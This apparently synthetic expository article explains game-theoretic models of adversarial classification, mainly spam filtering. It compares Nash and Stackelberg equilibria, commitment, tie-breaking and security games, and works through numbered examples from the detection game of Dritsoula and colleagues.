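# Stackelberg and Nash Equilibrium in Adversarial Classification: Who Commits First, and How Many Points an Attacker Needs

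## Classification as a game between a defender and an attacker

Adversarial classification is the task of telling harmful inputs from harmless ones when whoever makes the harmful inputs is trying to avoid detection. The inputs may be emails, computer programs, network connections or card payments. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class. In the simplest case there are two classes, and the classifier either flags an input as malicious or lets it through. It can err by flagging a harmless input (a false alarm) or passing a harmful one (a missed detection). The defender chooses the classifier, and the attacker chooses the malicious inputs. Researchers treat the problem as a game because neither player can choose well without some idea of what the other will do.

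### Why an opponent spoils the data

Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the rule to past examples, from a deployment stage, in which the fitted rule labels new ones. Expecting the rule to work on new examples relies on the assumption that they and the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution, which statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d. A filter that learned from last year's mail that the word "free" indicates spam is useful this year only if spammers still write "free".

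Spammers change their messages when the old ones stop working. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount how spammers misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005, spammers began to put the text inside an attached image. Defenders responded with software that reads text out of images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

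Data often drift even when nobody is hostile, and some learning methods allow for this. These methods don't help much against an attacker, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) started from this distinction in *Adversarial Classification*. For example, retraining a spam filter on recent spam fits it to messages that spammers wrote to evade the previous filter.

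An attacker can interfere at either stage. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs sent to a classifier that is already fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, usually by inserting or modifying examples. (Older papers call the two "exploratory" and "causative".) Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives an example of poisoning against the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam containing every word the filter knows, until it misfiles so much ordinary mail that the user switches it off. Controlling 1% of the training set was enough. But poisoning often requires some privileged access to training data and labels, and Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, judge evasion easier and more practical. Evasion has also drawn more of the research.

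### The spam game of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues gave both sides explicit payoffs. In their simplest experiment, the attacker gained 20 units for each spam email that got through and lost one unit for each word added to it, so the attacker could add about 20 words before the gain was used up. The defender gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false alarm, depending on the run.

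The filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence for or against spam and adds the evidence up. The attacker's best plan against it is to add the most innocent-looking words first and stop as soon as the total drops below the filter's threshold. If the effort would outweigh the gain from getting the email through, the attacker sends it unchanged. Because the defender knows this plan, the adversary-aware filter can estimate, for each incoming email, how likely it is that some spam, optimally altered by the attacker, would have become exactly that email, and classify it accordingly.

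On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, with the false-alarm penalty at 10, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spams before any tampering. After the attacker added words, it missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, and its false alarms fell from two to none. This is a complete recovery against one particular attacker, who optimises against a filter he assumes is unaware of him. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player in this set-up can adapt only once.

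When Dalvi and colleagues let the defender and attacker keep responding to each other, the game never settled, and the defender's payoff alternated between two values. The words that the attacker adds in one round become common in spam, so the next filter no longer treats them as signs of legitimate email. The attacker then drops them, and they become rare in spam again. The filter after that goes back to treating them as legitimate, so the attacker adds them again.

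Lowd and Meek raised another objection in *Adversarial Learning*. They thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, so they studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to evade it.

Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium directly. They stated that one exists in a special case, where each change to an input either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open. The problem was difficult partly because there are so many possible classifiers. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs, and since a classifier may flag any subset of them, there are 2 to the power 1,024 classifiers.

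### A detection game with two channels

This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, which a much smaller game can illustrate. Dritsoula and colleagues trace their model back to inspection games between a customs inspector and a smuggler, which Dresher and Maschler studied long before spam filters existed. Suppose goods can enter a country through a port or by a mountain road, and the inspector can check only one of them. The smuggler sends one shipment, worth 3 if it gets in through the port and 1 if it gets in by road, where only a small load fits. The shipment is worth nothing if the inspector checks the route it takes.

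| Smuggler's payoff | Smuggler uses the port | Smuggler uses the road |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks the port | 0 | 1 |
| Inspector checks the road | 3 | 0 |

The smuggling game is zero-sum because whatever the smuggler gains, the inspector loses. The spam game above is not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the spammer. A pure strategy is a single definite choice, such as "check the port". A best response is a choice that does at least as well as any other against a given opposing strategy, so the smuggler's best response to "check the port" is to use the road. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose without seeing each other's choice, and each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player would gain by changing only their own.

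No pair of pure strategies passes that test here, because in each of the table's four cells one player would rather switch. If both choose the port or both choose the road, the smuggler would rather take the other route. If they choose different routes, the inspector would rather check the one the smuggler is using.

A smuggler who always does the same thing can guarantee a payoff of only 0, and an inspector who always does the same thing can limit the loss to 1 at best, by staying at the port. A zero-sum game has no pure equilibrium when these two numbers differ, so this game has none. The lecture notes *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games* call the gap "wriggle-room", in which each player tries to find out the other's choice or disguise their own.

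Randomising closes the gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of choices that it plays with positive probability. Let the inspector check the port with probability q. The smuggler then expects 3(1 − q) from the port and q from the road. If the port paid more he would always use it, and the inspector would want to be there all the time. If the road paid more, the reverse. So an equilibrium in which both players mix has to make the smuggler indifferent:

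3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 3/4.

Suppose the smuggler uses the port with probability p. The inspector expects to lose 1 − p when checking the port and 3p when checking the road. These losses are equal when p = 1/4, which gives the smuggler an expected payoff of 3/4 whichever route the inspector checks. This payoff is the value of the game, meaning that with mixed strategies the smuggler can guarantee at least 3/4 on average and the inspector can guarantee losing no more than that.

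An inspector who departs from these odds does worse, provided the smuggler responds. At q = 0.6 the port is worth 1.2 to the smuggler, and at q = 0.9 the road is worth 0.9, both more than the 0.75 the smuggler gets at the original odds.

The smuggler mostly avoids the lucrative port because the inspector is usually there. In a game like this, the opponent's payoffs determine how often each player chooses each option. Loiseau's lectures contain a version that is not zero-sum, in which an attacker chooses whether to attack and a defender chooses whether to pay for monitoring. With illustrative numbers, if the attacker gains 4 from an unwatched attack and loses 1 from a watched one, the defender must monitor 80% of the time, whatever monitoring costs. If the defender gains 5 by catching an attack, loses 4 by missing one and loses 1 by monitoring when there is no attack, the attacker attacks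 10% of the time, however much a successful attack is worth to him.

Some detection games do have a pure equilibrium. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses a two-by-two game over a model that vehicles train jointly. If poisoning leaves the attacker better off even against an active defence, and defending against it leaves the defender better off, then "attack" and "defend" are best responses to each other and neither player needs to randomise. The best responses cycle if attacking is worthwhile only against an undefended system and defending is still worthwhile during an attack. Dritsoula and colleagues find that most instances of interest in their classification game also have no pure equilibrium, since an attacker who knows what a fixed classifier flags can avoid it, and a defender who knows the attacker's one input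 can flag it.

### Two descriptions of a randomising defender

The customs example becomes a classification problem if we replace channels with inputs. A deterministic classifier is a list of inputs to flag, so "check the port" is the classifier that flags only the port. A defender who randomises draws one such classifier at random, called the realised classifier. The attacker may know the probabilities but does not see the draw.

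We can also describe the same defender by its detection probabilities. The detection probability of an input v is the chance that the defender flags v, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the classifiers in the lottery that flag v. The inspector's detection probabilities are 3/4 for the port and 1/4 for the road.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that in their game the second description keeps everything that affects either player's payoff. An attacker who sends v gets a reward R(v) and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender flags it, so his expected payoff is R(v) minus that penalty times the detection probability of v. The defender's false-alarm penalty also depends only on how often the defender flags each input that legitimate users send. Two lotteries with the same detection probabilities therefore give both players the same expected payoffs.

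They also prove the converse: if every classifier is available, any assignment of detection probabilities to inputs comes from some lottery. The construction is short. Say the defender wants to flag three inputs, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Then

- flag all three with probability 0.2,
- flag only b and c with probability 0.3,
- flag only c with probability 0.4,
- flag nothing with probability 0.1.

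Input b is flagged in the first two cases, for a total probability of 0.5, and the other two also come out right. The inspector must check exactly one of the two channels, so the two detection probabilities must add up to 1. A defender who can choose any classifier doesn't have this constraint, but the penalty for false alarms discourages flagging everything.

More than one lottery gives these detection probabilities. If the defender instead tosses a separate biased coin for each of a, b and c, the three probabilities stay the same, but all eight possible classifiers can come up, whereas the construction above used four. The word "support" is therefore ambiguous for the defender. The support of the lottery is a set of deterministic classifiers, and its size can change without affecting either player's payoff. The set of inputs with a positive detection probability is separate, and in this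 example it has three members under both lotteries. A defender who never randomises has one classifier in the support, but that classifier may flag a million inputs. The attacker's support is unambiguous because his pure strategies are the inputs themselves.

The equivalence depends on the attacker sending one input per draw. If he could try both a and b against the same realised classifier, at least one would get through with probability 0.8 under the first lottery and 0.9 under the separate coins.

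Work on neural networks uses the same two descriptions. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines a randomised classifier as a map from each input to a distribution over labels, then builds such maps by drawing from a base set of deterministic classifiers. The attacker knows everything about the classifier except the outcome of the draw. The base set is usually limited, for instance to linear classifiers, and the defender then cannot produce every pattern of detection probabilities.

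### Who sees what, and how many inputs an attack needs

If the smuggler learns the inspector's odds, three to one in favour of the port, and the inspector cannot change them, port and road are each worth 3/4 to the smuggler. He then needs only one channel, and can take the road every time without losing anything. But if the inspector could respond to that habit by checking only the road, the smuggler's payoff would drop to zero. The smuggler's one-in-four mixture prevents the inspector from exploiting his choices, but it earns him no more against fixed odds.

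So the number of inputs in an attack depends on who sees whose choice. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that commitment. Which of these describes a real filter is partly a question of fact, and the answer can change what the defender should do. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies a classifier that may decline to answer. Declining near the boundary between the two classes is the best policy against an attacker who already knows where the boundary is, but the worst against one who is still looking for it, because he can infer from each refusal that he is close.

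Two channels are too few to show whether attacks concentrate. A spam filter faces a vast number of possible emails, so it matters whether an optimal attacker needs only a handful of them or must spread his attacks as widely as the defender spreads the checks.

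## What it means to commit first

To commit is to choose first and be unable to change the choice afterwards. A company that ships a spam filter has committed to it until the next update. The idea comes from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg used it in 1934 to study competing firms.

Call the player who commits the leader and the player who then responds the follower. Write x for the leader's strategy, y for the follower's, and u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) for their expected payoffs. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, define a Stackelberg equilibrium as a commitment x\* together with a rule f, which gives the follower's response to every possible commitment. The pair has to meet two conditions:

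- f(x) is a best response to x, so u_F(x, f(x)) ≥ u_F(x, y) for every x and y;
- no other commitment pays the leader more once the follower has responded, so u_L(x\*, f(x\*)) ≥ u_L(x, f(x)) for every x.

In a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the leader's condition is u_L(x\*, y\*) ≥ u_L(x, y\*) for every x. Each player treats the opponent's choice as fixed when considering a switch, whereas a Stackelberg leader expects the follower to react.

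### A game in which moving first pays

A two-by-two game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2017) shows how much committing first can matter. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, because U gives the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to U is L. So (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

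If the leader commits to D, the follower sees this and plays R, and the leader gets 2. The leader would then prefer to switch to U and get 3, so the commitment works only if the leader can't switch.

Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, considers a leader who can commit to a mixture, playing U with probability p. The follower's expected payoff is p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. The leader then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and 2.499 at p = 0.499. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and if he still plays R, the leader gets 2.5.

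So a pure commitment doubles the leader's payoff here, and a mixed one adds another half a unit. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the same game with one unit added to each of the leader's payoffs, and concludes that a leader who can't randomise gains nothing from committing. That is wrong, because the leader gets 2 at the Nash equilibrium, 3 by committing to the second row, and 3.5 by committing to the even mixture, so the leader can get two thirds of the gain without randomising.

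### What the follower gets to see

"The defender commits first" can describe quite different situations, depending on whether the defender randomises and on how much the attacker finds out. The attacker can also commit first.

| Who commits, and to what | What the other player sees | How the other player responds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, to one classifier | The classifier | Attacker sends the most rewarding input that it passes |
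| Defender, to a lottery over classifiers | The probabilities | Attacker weighs each input's reward against its detection probability |
| Defender, to a lottery over classifiers | The probabilities and the realised classifier | Attacker sends the most rewarding input that the realised classifier passes |
| Defender, to a classifier or a lottery | Nothing | Attacker has to guess, as in a simultaneous game |
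| Attacker, to one input | The input | Defender flags it, if that is worth the false alarms |
| Attacker, to a mixture of inputs | The probabilities, for instance from past attacks | Defender picks the classifier that does best against that mixture |

The customs inspector example shows how much a smuggler gains from seeing the realised draw as well as the odds. If the odds are three to one that the inspector is at the port, a smuggler who knows only the odds expects to earn 3/4. A smuggler who can also see where the inspector went that day takes the other route, earning 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, or 1.5 on average. If the smuggler can see him, the inspector would do better to stay at the port every day and lose 1.

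This holds generally, because when the follower sees the result of the draw, the leader's payoff is the average of what each pure choice would earn as a commitment. Randomizing therefore can't beat committing to the best of those choices. If a defender draws one classifier at random and ships it to everybody, and attackers can buy a copy and test it, the situation is close to the third row of the table. Drawing a new classifier for each email keeps the defender in the situation described by the second row.

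The fourth row depends on a distinction between moving first and being seen to have moved, which Bagwell (1995) drew in *Commitment and observability in games*. He found that even slight noise in what the follower observes removes the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game must choose U or D without randomizing, and the follower misreads the move 1% of the time. If both players expect D, the follower will treat any sighting of U as a misreading and still play R. But then the leader can play U and get 3, so D followed by R is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is U followed by L, which gives the leader 1, the same as when both players move simultaneously.

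Van Damme and Hurkens, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With mixing allowed, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. Conitzer's game with 1% noise has one too, in which the leader plays D 99% of the time. The follower always answers an apparent D with R, and answers an apparent U with R slightly less than half the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and the leader earns about 1.99, almost the full 2. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* adds some experimental evidence. It describes a test of four versions of a similar game, each with a different quality of signal, in which experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A little noise therefore probably doesn't destroy the value of commitment, but commitment has no value if the follower can't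 observe the leader's choice at all.

### Why a mixed commitment never costs the leader

Moving first in rock-paper-scissors is a bad idea if it means announcing "rock". The inspector has the same problem, since the loss is at least 1 with a pure commitment and only 3/4 at the Nash equilibrium. Mixed commitments remove this disadvantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that the best mixed commitment gives the leader a payoff at least as high as any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

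If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, a leader who commits first can always get at least their payoff from any Nash equilibrium. If the leader commits to their strategy from that equilibrium, every pure strategy the follower plays in it with positive probability is a best response. The leader's Nash payoff is an average over those responses, so the one that is best for the leader gives at least that average. The leader may do better with another commitment, as in Conitzer's game.

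If the follower can break ties either way, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in an interval, so the comparison is between that interval and the range of Nash payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that the leader still does at least as well in this sense. They also show that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, which matters for a filter that faces several independent spammers, unless they can reasonably be treated as one attacker.

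The theorem compares a player's payoff as leader with the same player's payoff in a simultaneous game. It doesn't show that leading is better than following. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who sees the leader commit to a pure strategy can always win.

When the best commitment is pure, moving first usually gains the leader nothing over the best Nash equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in non-degenerate two-player games (roughly, those without coincidental ties), such a commitment and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. If they didn't, the leader would have a better reply to the follower's action and could shift a little probability onto it. A follower with a strict preference wouldn't change their response to such a small shift, so the leader would gain, contradicting the assumption that the original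 commitment was the best one. Committing to D in Conitzer's game is not optimal for this reason. Moving some probability from D to U raises the leader's payoff, and the follower keeps playing R until the probability of U reaches one half.

### Is it a separate concept?

A game theorist could object that Stackelberg and Nash are one solution concept applied to two different games. We can write down a larger game in which the leader chooses a probability distribution and the follower's strategy specifies a response to each possible distribution. The Stackelberg outcome is then a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, specifically a subgame perfect one, in which each player's plan stays optimal from every point onwards.

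Conitzer accepts that this is correct but thinks it is unhelpful. The larger game is infinite because the leader can commit to any of infinitely many distributions. Rounding probabilities to whole percentages makes it finite, but a leader with ten pure strategies still has about 4.3 trillion distributions to choose from.

The direct method is much easier. For each pure strategy of the follower, it finds the commitment with the highest payoff for the leader among those to which that strategy is a best response. Each search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The leader then chooses the best of these commitments. In the two-by-two game, the best commitment that induces L is to play U all the time, which gives the leader 1. The best one that induces R is the even mixture, which gives 2.5, so the leader chooses the mixture. The running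 time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, whereas nobody knows a method that fast for finding a Nash equilibrium in general. A payoff table with a row for every possible classifier is still far too large, so a defender needs further structure to exploit.

He also compares Stackelberg commitment with correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither can gain by disobeying. This too is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game with added signals, but game theorists still study it as a separate concept. If we take the linear program for the leader's best correlated equilibrium and remove the requirement that the leader be willing to obey, the new program computes the best Stackelberg commitment. Removing a constraint can't lower the maximum, so the leader does at least as well by committing as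 in any correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Zamir had already proved in a different way.

Conitzer still sees a use for the larger game in some questions, such as what rational players would believe and do. But it is more natural to ask what a defender gains by committing if we treat Nash and Stackelberg as two solutions of one classification game, because we can then subtract one payoff from the other.

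### Who decides a tie

In Conitzer's game, the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower, who is indifferent between L and R, chooses R. If he chooses L, the same commitment gives the leader 0.5. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one he breaks them against the leader.

Most researchers use the strong version mainly because the weak one may not exist, even though the weak one seems more cautious, especially when the follower is an attacker. In this example, under weak tie-breaking, the leader's payoff rises towards 2.5 as p approaches 1/2 but drops to 0.5 at p = 1/2, so the leader has no best commitment.

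The usual defence of the strong version is that the leader doesn't need the follower to break ties in its favour. By committing to p = 0.499 instead of 0.5, the leader makes R strictly better for the follower and gives up 0.001. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that this works in generic games. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) states the result by comparing the highest and lowest leader payoffs. The highest is what the best commitment earns if ties go the leader's way, and the lowest is what the leader can get arbitrarily close to even if ties go against it. The two are equal for almost all payoff tables.

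They then prove that the commitment is more fragile than this suggests. For almost all payoff tables, the best commitment is unique. It is either pure, with no tie for the follower to break, or mixed and exactly at a tie, where the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. Moving slightly off the tie fixes this only if the follower never makes mistakes. At p = 0.49, if the follower plays L instead of R, he loses just 0.02 and the leader loses 2. A leader who isn't sure of the follower's payoffs or arithmetic should move further from the tie. At p = 0.4, the leader gives up 0.1, but the follower would lose 0.2 by playing L.

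Guo and colleagues instead object that the small adjustment may be impossible. They study security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks a target to attack. In one of their examples, a single guard can cover either the first three of four targets together or the fourth alone.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded / guarded |
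|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

In the strong equilibrium, the guard spends half the time on each assignment. Attacking any of the first three targets then gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0, and attacking the fourth gives him −2. Under the strong rule, he breaks the three-way tie by attacking target 2, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 50.

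No small change in coverage will get the attacker to choose target 2. If the guard covers the first three targets slightly less than half the time, the attacker strictly prefers target 3, and if slightly more than half, he strictly prefers target 1. Either way the defender gets about 0. The defender can't lower the coverage of target 2 alone, because the guard covers it together with its neighbours. The defender can reliably get at most about 8.8, by covering the first three targets roughly 9/14 of the time and steering the attacker to target 4. Guo and colleagues call this an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium.

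This is consistent with the theorem about almost all games, because strong and weak tie-breaking agree once the attacker's payoff for hitting target 2 unguarded moves slightly away from 2. If the payoff is 2.01, a narrow range of commitments makes target 2 his strict favourite, so the defender can get about 50. If it is 1.99, target 2 is never a best response, so even the strong equilibrium gives the defender only 8.8. But a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs only to within 1% can't tell which of these games it is playing, so I would hesitate to use the theorem to defend the optimistic number.

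The obstacle disappears if the guard is allowed to skip targets. Guo and colleagues prove that when every subset of an allowed assignment is also allowed, any strong equilibrium in which the attacked target has some coverage is inducible. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. A defender who can flag any set of inputs can lower the detection probability of one email without changing the others, but a defender limited to a class such as linear classifiers changes many detection probabilities at once and may face the same obstacle as the guard.

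The problem also occurs in randomly generated games. Guo and colleagues generated 50 random security games for each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. Depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the defender could induce in 18% to 38% of the games. In 4% to 14% of the games, another commitment guaranteed the defender more than the strong equilibrium commitment did.

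### When the order of moves makes no difference

In a zero-sum game, ties between the follower's best responses don't affect the leader, because responses that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff. With mixed strategies, the order of moves doesn't matter either. In the customs game, the smuggler's expected payoff is 3/4 whether the inspector commits first to the equilibrium odds or the smuggler commits first to his own. With pure strategies, the smuggler would get 1 if the inspector went first and 0 if the smuggler went first.

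John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. Let g(x, y) be the attacker's expected payoff when the defender plays x and the attacker plays y. If the defender moves first, the result is min over x of max over y of g(x, y), or "minmax". If the attacker moves first, it is "maxmin", with the two operations swapped. Moving second can't hurt, so maxmin ≤ minmax. For the other direction, take a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), which always exists in a finite game with mixed strategies. Then

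minmax ≤ max over y of g(x\*, y) = g(x\*, y\*) = min over x of g(x, y\*) ≤ maxmin.

The two equalities hold because each strategy is a best response to the other. So minmax and maxmin both equal the value of the game, and the leader's Stackelberg strategies are the same as its Nash strategies, whichever player leads.

Each assumption in this argument can fail for a classifier. The attacker may see which classifier the defender drew, or the defender may be unable to randomise. Either failure brings back the gap between 1 and 0.

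The order of moves can also matter because of the shape of the payoff. Maurice Sion's more general minimax theorem covers continuous choices if the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. Suppose the defender picks a number x between 0 and 1, the attacker picks y in the same range, and the attacker earns (x − y)² at the defender's expense. A defender who moves first picks 1/2 and loses 1/4, while one who moves second copies the attacker and loses nothing. The theorem doesn't apply because the payoff is convex in y, not concave. If the attacker instead picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss that the defender can't see, the defender's lowest expected loss is 1/4 even when moving second.

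Neural networks generally lack this convex-concave shape. In adversarial training, the defender fits a network to examples that the attacker has altered to cause the largest error. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is a sequential game, although much of the research treats it as simultaneous. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) also treats the minimising player, here the defender, as a Stackelberg leader. Under mild conditions, an optimal first move exists even when no Nash equilibrium does, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

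*Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) points out that order can also matter when the leader's choice changes what the follower is allowed to do. For example, a model might allow the attacker only inputs that the chosen classifier passes. A zero-sum game with infinitely many inputs can also lack a value, even when both players randomise, if the payoff jumps, as an attacker's reward does at the edge of what a classifier flags.

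The most common complication in spam filtering is false alarms. They keep the game from being zero-sum, so the minimax theorem no longer guarantees that the order of moves is irrelevant. The detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues includes a penalty for false alarms, and in that game the order matters to the attacker but not to the defender.

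## A detection game in which moving first helps only the attacker

In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, a defender tries to pick out the attackers among the users of a system. Each user is an attacker with probability p and produces one input v, such as an app submitted to a store or a pattern of visits to a server. Ordinary users aren't trying to get past the classifier, so their inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution P_N, which both players know. The attacker picks his input and the defender picks a classifier, and neither sees the other's choice.

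### The payoffs

If the attacker sends v and the defender uses classifier c, the attacker's payoff is

U_A(v, c) = R(v) − c_d × [c flags v],

where the bracket equals 1 if c flags v and 0 if it doesn't. R(v) is the reward from the attack and c_d is the cost of detection. The attacker keeps the reward even when the defender flags him, because the model is meant for cases where detection comes late. By the time an app store removes a malicious app, its owner has already made money from it, and detection costs him only the future income.

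The defender's payoff is

U_D(v, c) = −U_A(v, c) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of ordinary users whose input c flags).

In the first term, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so catching an attacker is worth c_d. The second term is the penalty for false alarms, c_fa for each one. Since (1 − p)/p is the number of ordinary users per attacker, the formula gives the defender's payoff per attacker. The false-alarm term depends on the classifier but not on what the attacker sends, and most of the results below follow from this.

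A game with three inputs is small enough to solve by hand. The payoffs are those of the paper's model, but the numbers are made up. Suppose 40% of users are attackers, so there are 1.5 ordinary users per attacker, and the penalties for detection and for a false alarm are both 4.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of ordinary users who send it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
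| False-alarm cost of always flagging it | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the defender flags the three inputs with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the attacker sends them with probabilities 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The attacker gets 1 from input 1, 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 from input 2, and 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 from input 3, so he can't gain by changing his mixture. If the defender always flagged input 2, she would gain 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 from catching attackers and lose 1.8 to false alarms. For input 3, the gain and loss are both 0.6, so she can't do better by flagging either input more or less often. Flagging input 1 would gain her only 1.6 and lose her 3.6, so she never flags it.

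The attacker's payoff is 1. The defender loses that 1 plus 0.75 in false alarms (a quarter of 1.8 and half of 0.6), so its payoff is −1.75.

### From every classifier to a few thresholds

There are 2^n ways to classify n inputs, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs at most n + 1 of them. These are the threshold classifiers, each of which flags every input whose reward to the attacker reaches some cutoff. With three inputs, they flag all three, the two with the highest rewards, only the highest, or none. The earlier case of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs, so the defender has only 1,025 classifiers to consider.

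The proof uses the earlier result that only detection probabilities affect the payoffs. In equilibrium, the defender never flags an input that ordinary users send and the attacker doesn't, since this would cause false alarms and catch nobody. If the attacker sends two different inputs, he must expect the same payoff from both, so the one with the higher reward must have the higher detection probability. Among inputs that ordinary users send, the detection probability therefore never falls as the reward rises.

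The defender can produce any pattern of this kind by choosing the threshold at random with suitable probabilities. In the example, the defender sets the threshold at 2 with probability 0.25, sets it at 3 with probability 0.25, and flags nothing the rest of the time. A threshold of 2 flags both inputs and a threshold of 3 flags only input 3, so input 2 is flagged with probability 0.25 and input 3 with probability 0.5, as required.

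The defender doesn't have to use thresholds but loses nothing by doing so. In practice, the classifier should be based on the attacker's reward. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary between the classes regardless of that reward. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that such a classifier does worse than the best one unless the reward has the same shape.

### What each side does in equilibrium

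Put the possible rewards in increasing order, r_1 < r_2 < … < r_n. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the threshold game has a lowest attacked reward r_k. The attacker sends nothing with a lower reward, and the defender flags nothing with a lower reward. Above r_k,

- the defender uses the threshold r_i with probability (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d;
- the attacker sends inputs of reward r_i with probability ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P_N(r_i).

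The attacker's formula can fail at r_k, where he puts his remaining probability, and at the top reward if the defender always flags it.

The first formula keeps the attacker indifferent, because any increase in reward is matched by an equal increase in the expected penalty from detection. The second keeps the defender indifferent between flagging r_i and ignoring it. The attacker therefore copies ordinary behaviour, scaled up by a constant, on the inputs with the highest rewards. In the example the constant is 1.5, which turns ordinary shares of 0.3 and 0.1 into attack probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. The formula would allow 0.9 on input 1, but only 0.4 of the attack probability is left.

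The attacker copies ordinary users because, if he sent input 3 more than 15% of the time, the defender would do best to flag it every time.

When several inputs have the same reward, the attacker spreads his attacks over all of them in proportion to how often each occurs in ordinary use, as long as their detection probability is strictly between 0 and 1. He may therefore need a very large number of different inputs. Suppose he chooses at each of ten moments whether to hit one of two targets or do nothing, which gives 59,049 possible sequences. If the reward depends only on how often he hits each target, there are at most 66 different rewards, but he may still have to use thousands of sequences.

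In the main numerical example of Dritsoula and colleagues, an attacker hits a target between 0 and 100 times and earns 1 per hit, which gives 101 possible rewards. He loses 120 if he is detected, and the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. Attackers make up 20% of users. Ordinary users access the target 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.2.

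With these numbers, the formulas give an attacker who uses every number of hits from 23 to 100. The defender uses every threshold from 24 to 100, each with probability 1/120, and flags nothing the remaining 36% of the time. Each player therefore mixes over 78 pure strategies, so the claim that the attacker needs only a few inputs while the defender needs many classifiers doesn't hold here.

The attacker's and defender's probabilities differ more than their supports do. About 97% of attacks use between 23 and 30 hits, because ordinary users rarely go higher and the attacker has to copy them. The defender uses all 77 thresholds with equal probability. So a claim that attackers concentrate could be roughly true of where most attacks fall but false of the support.

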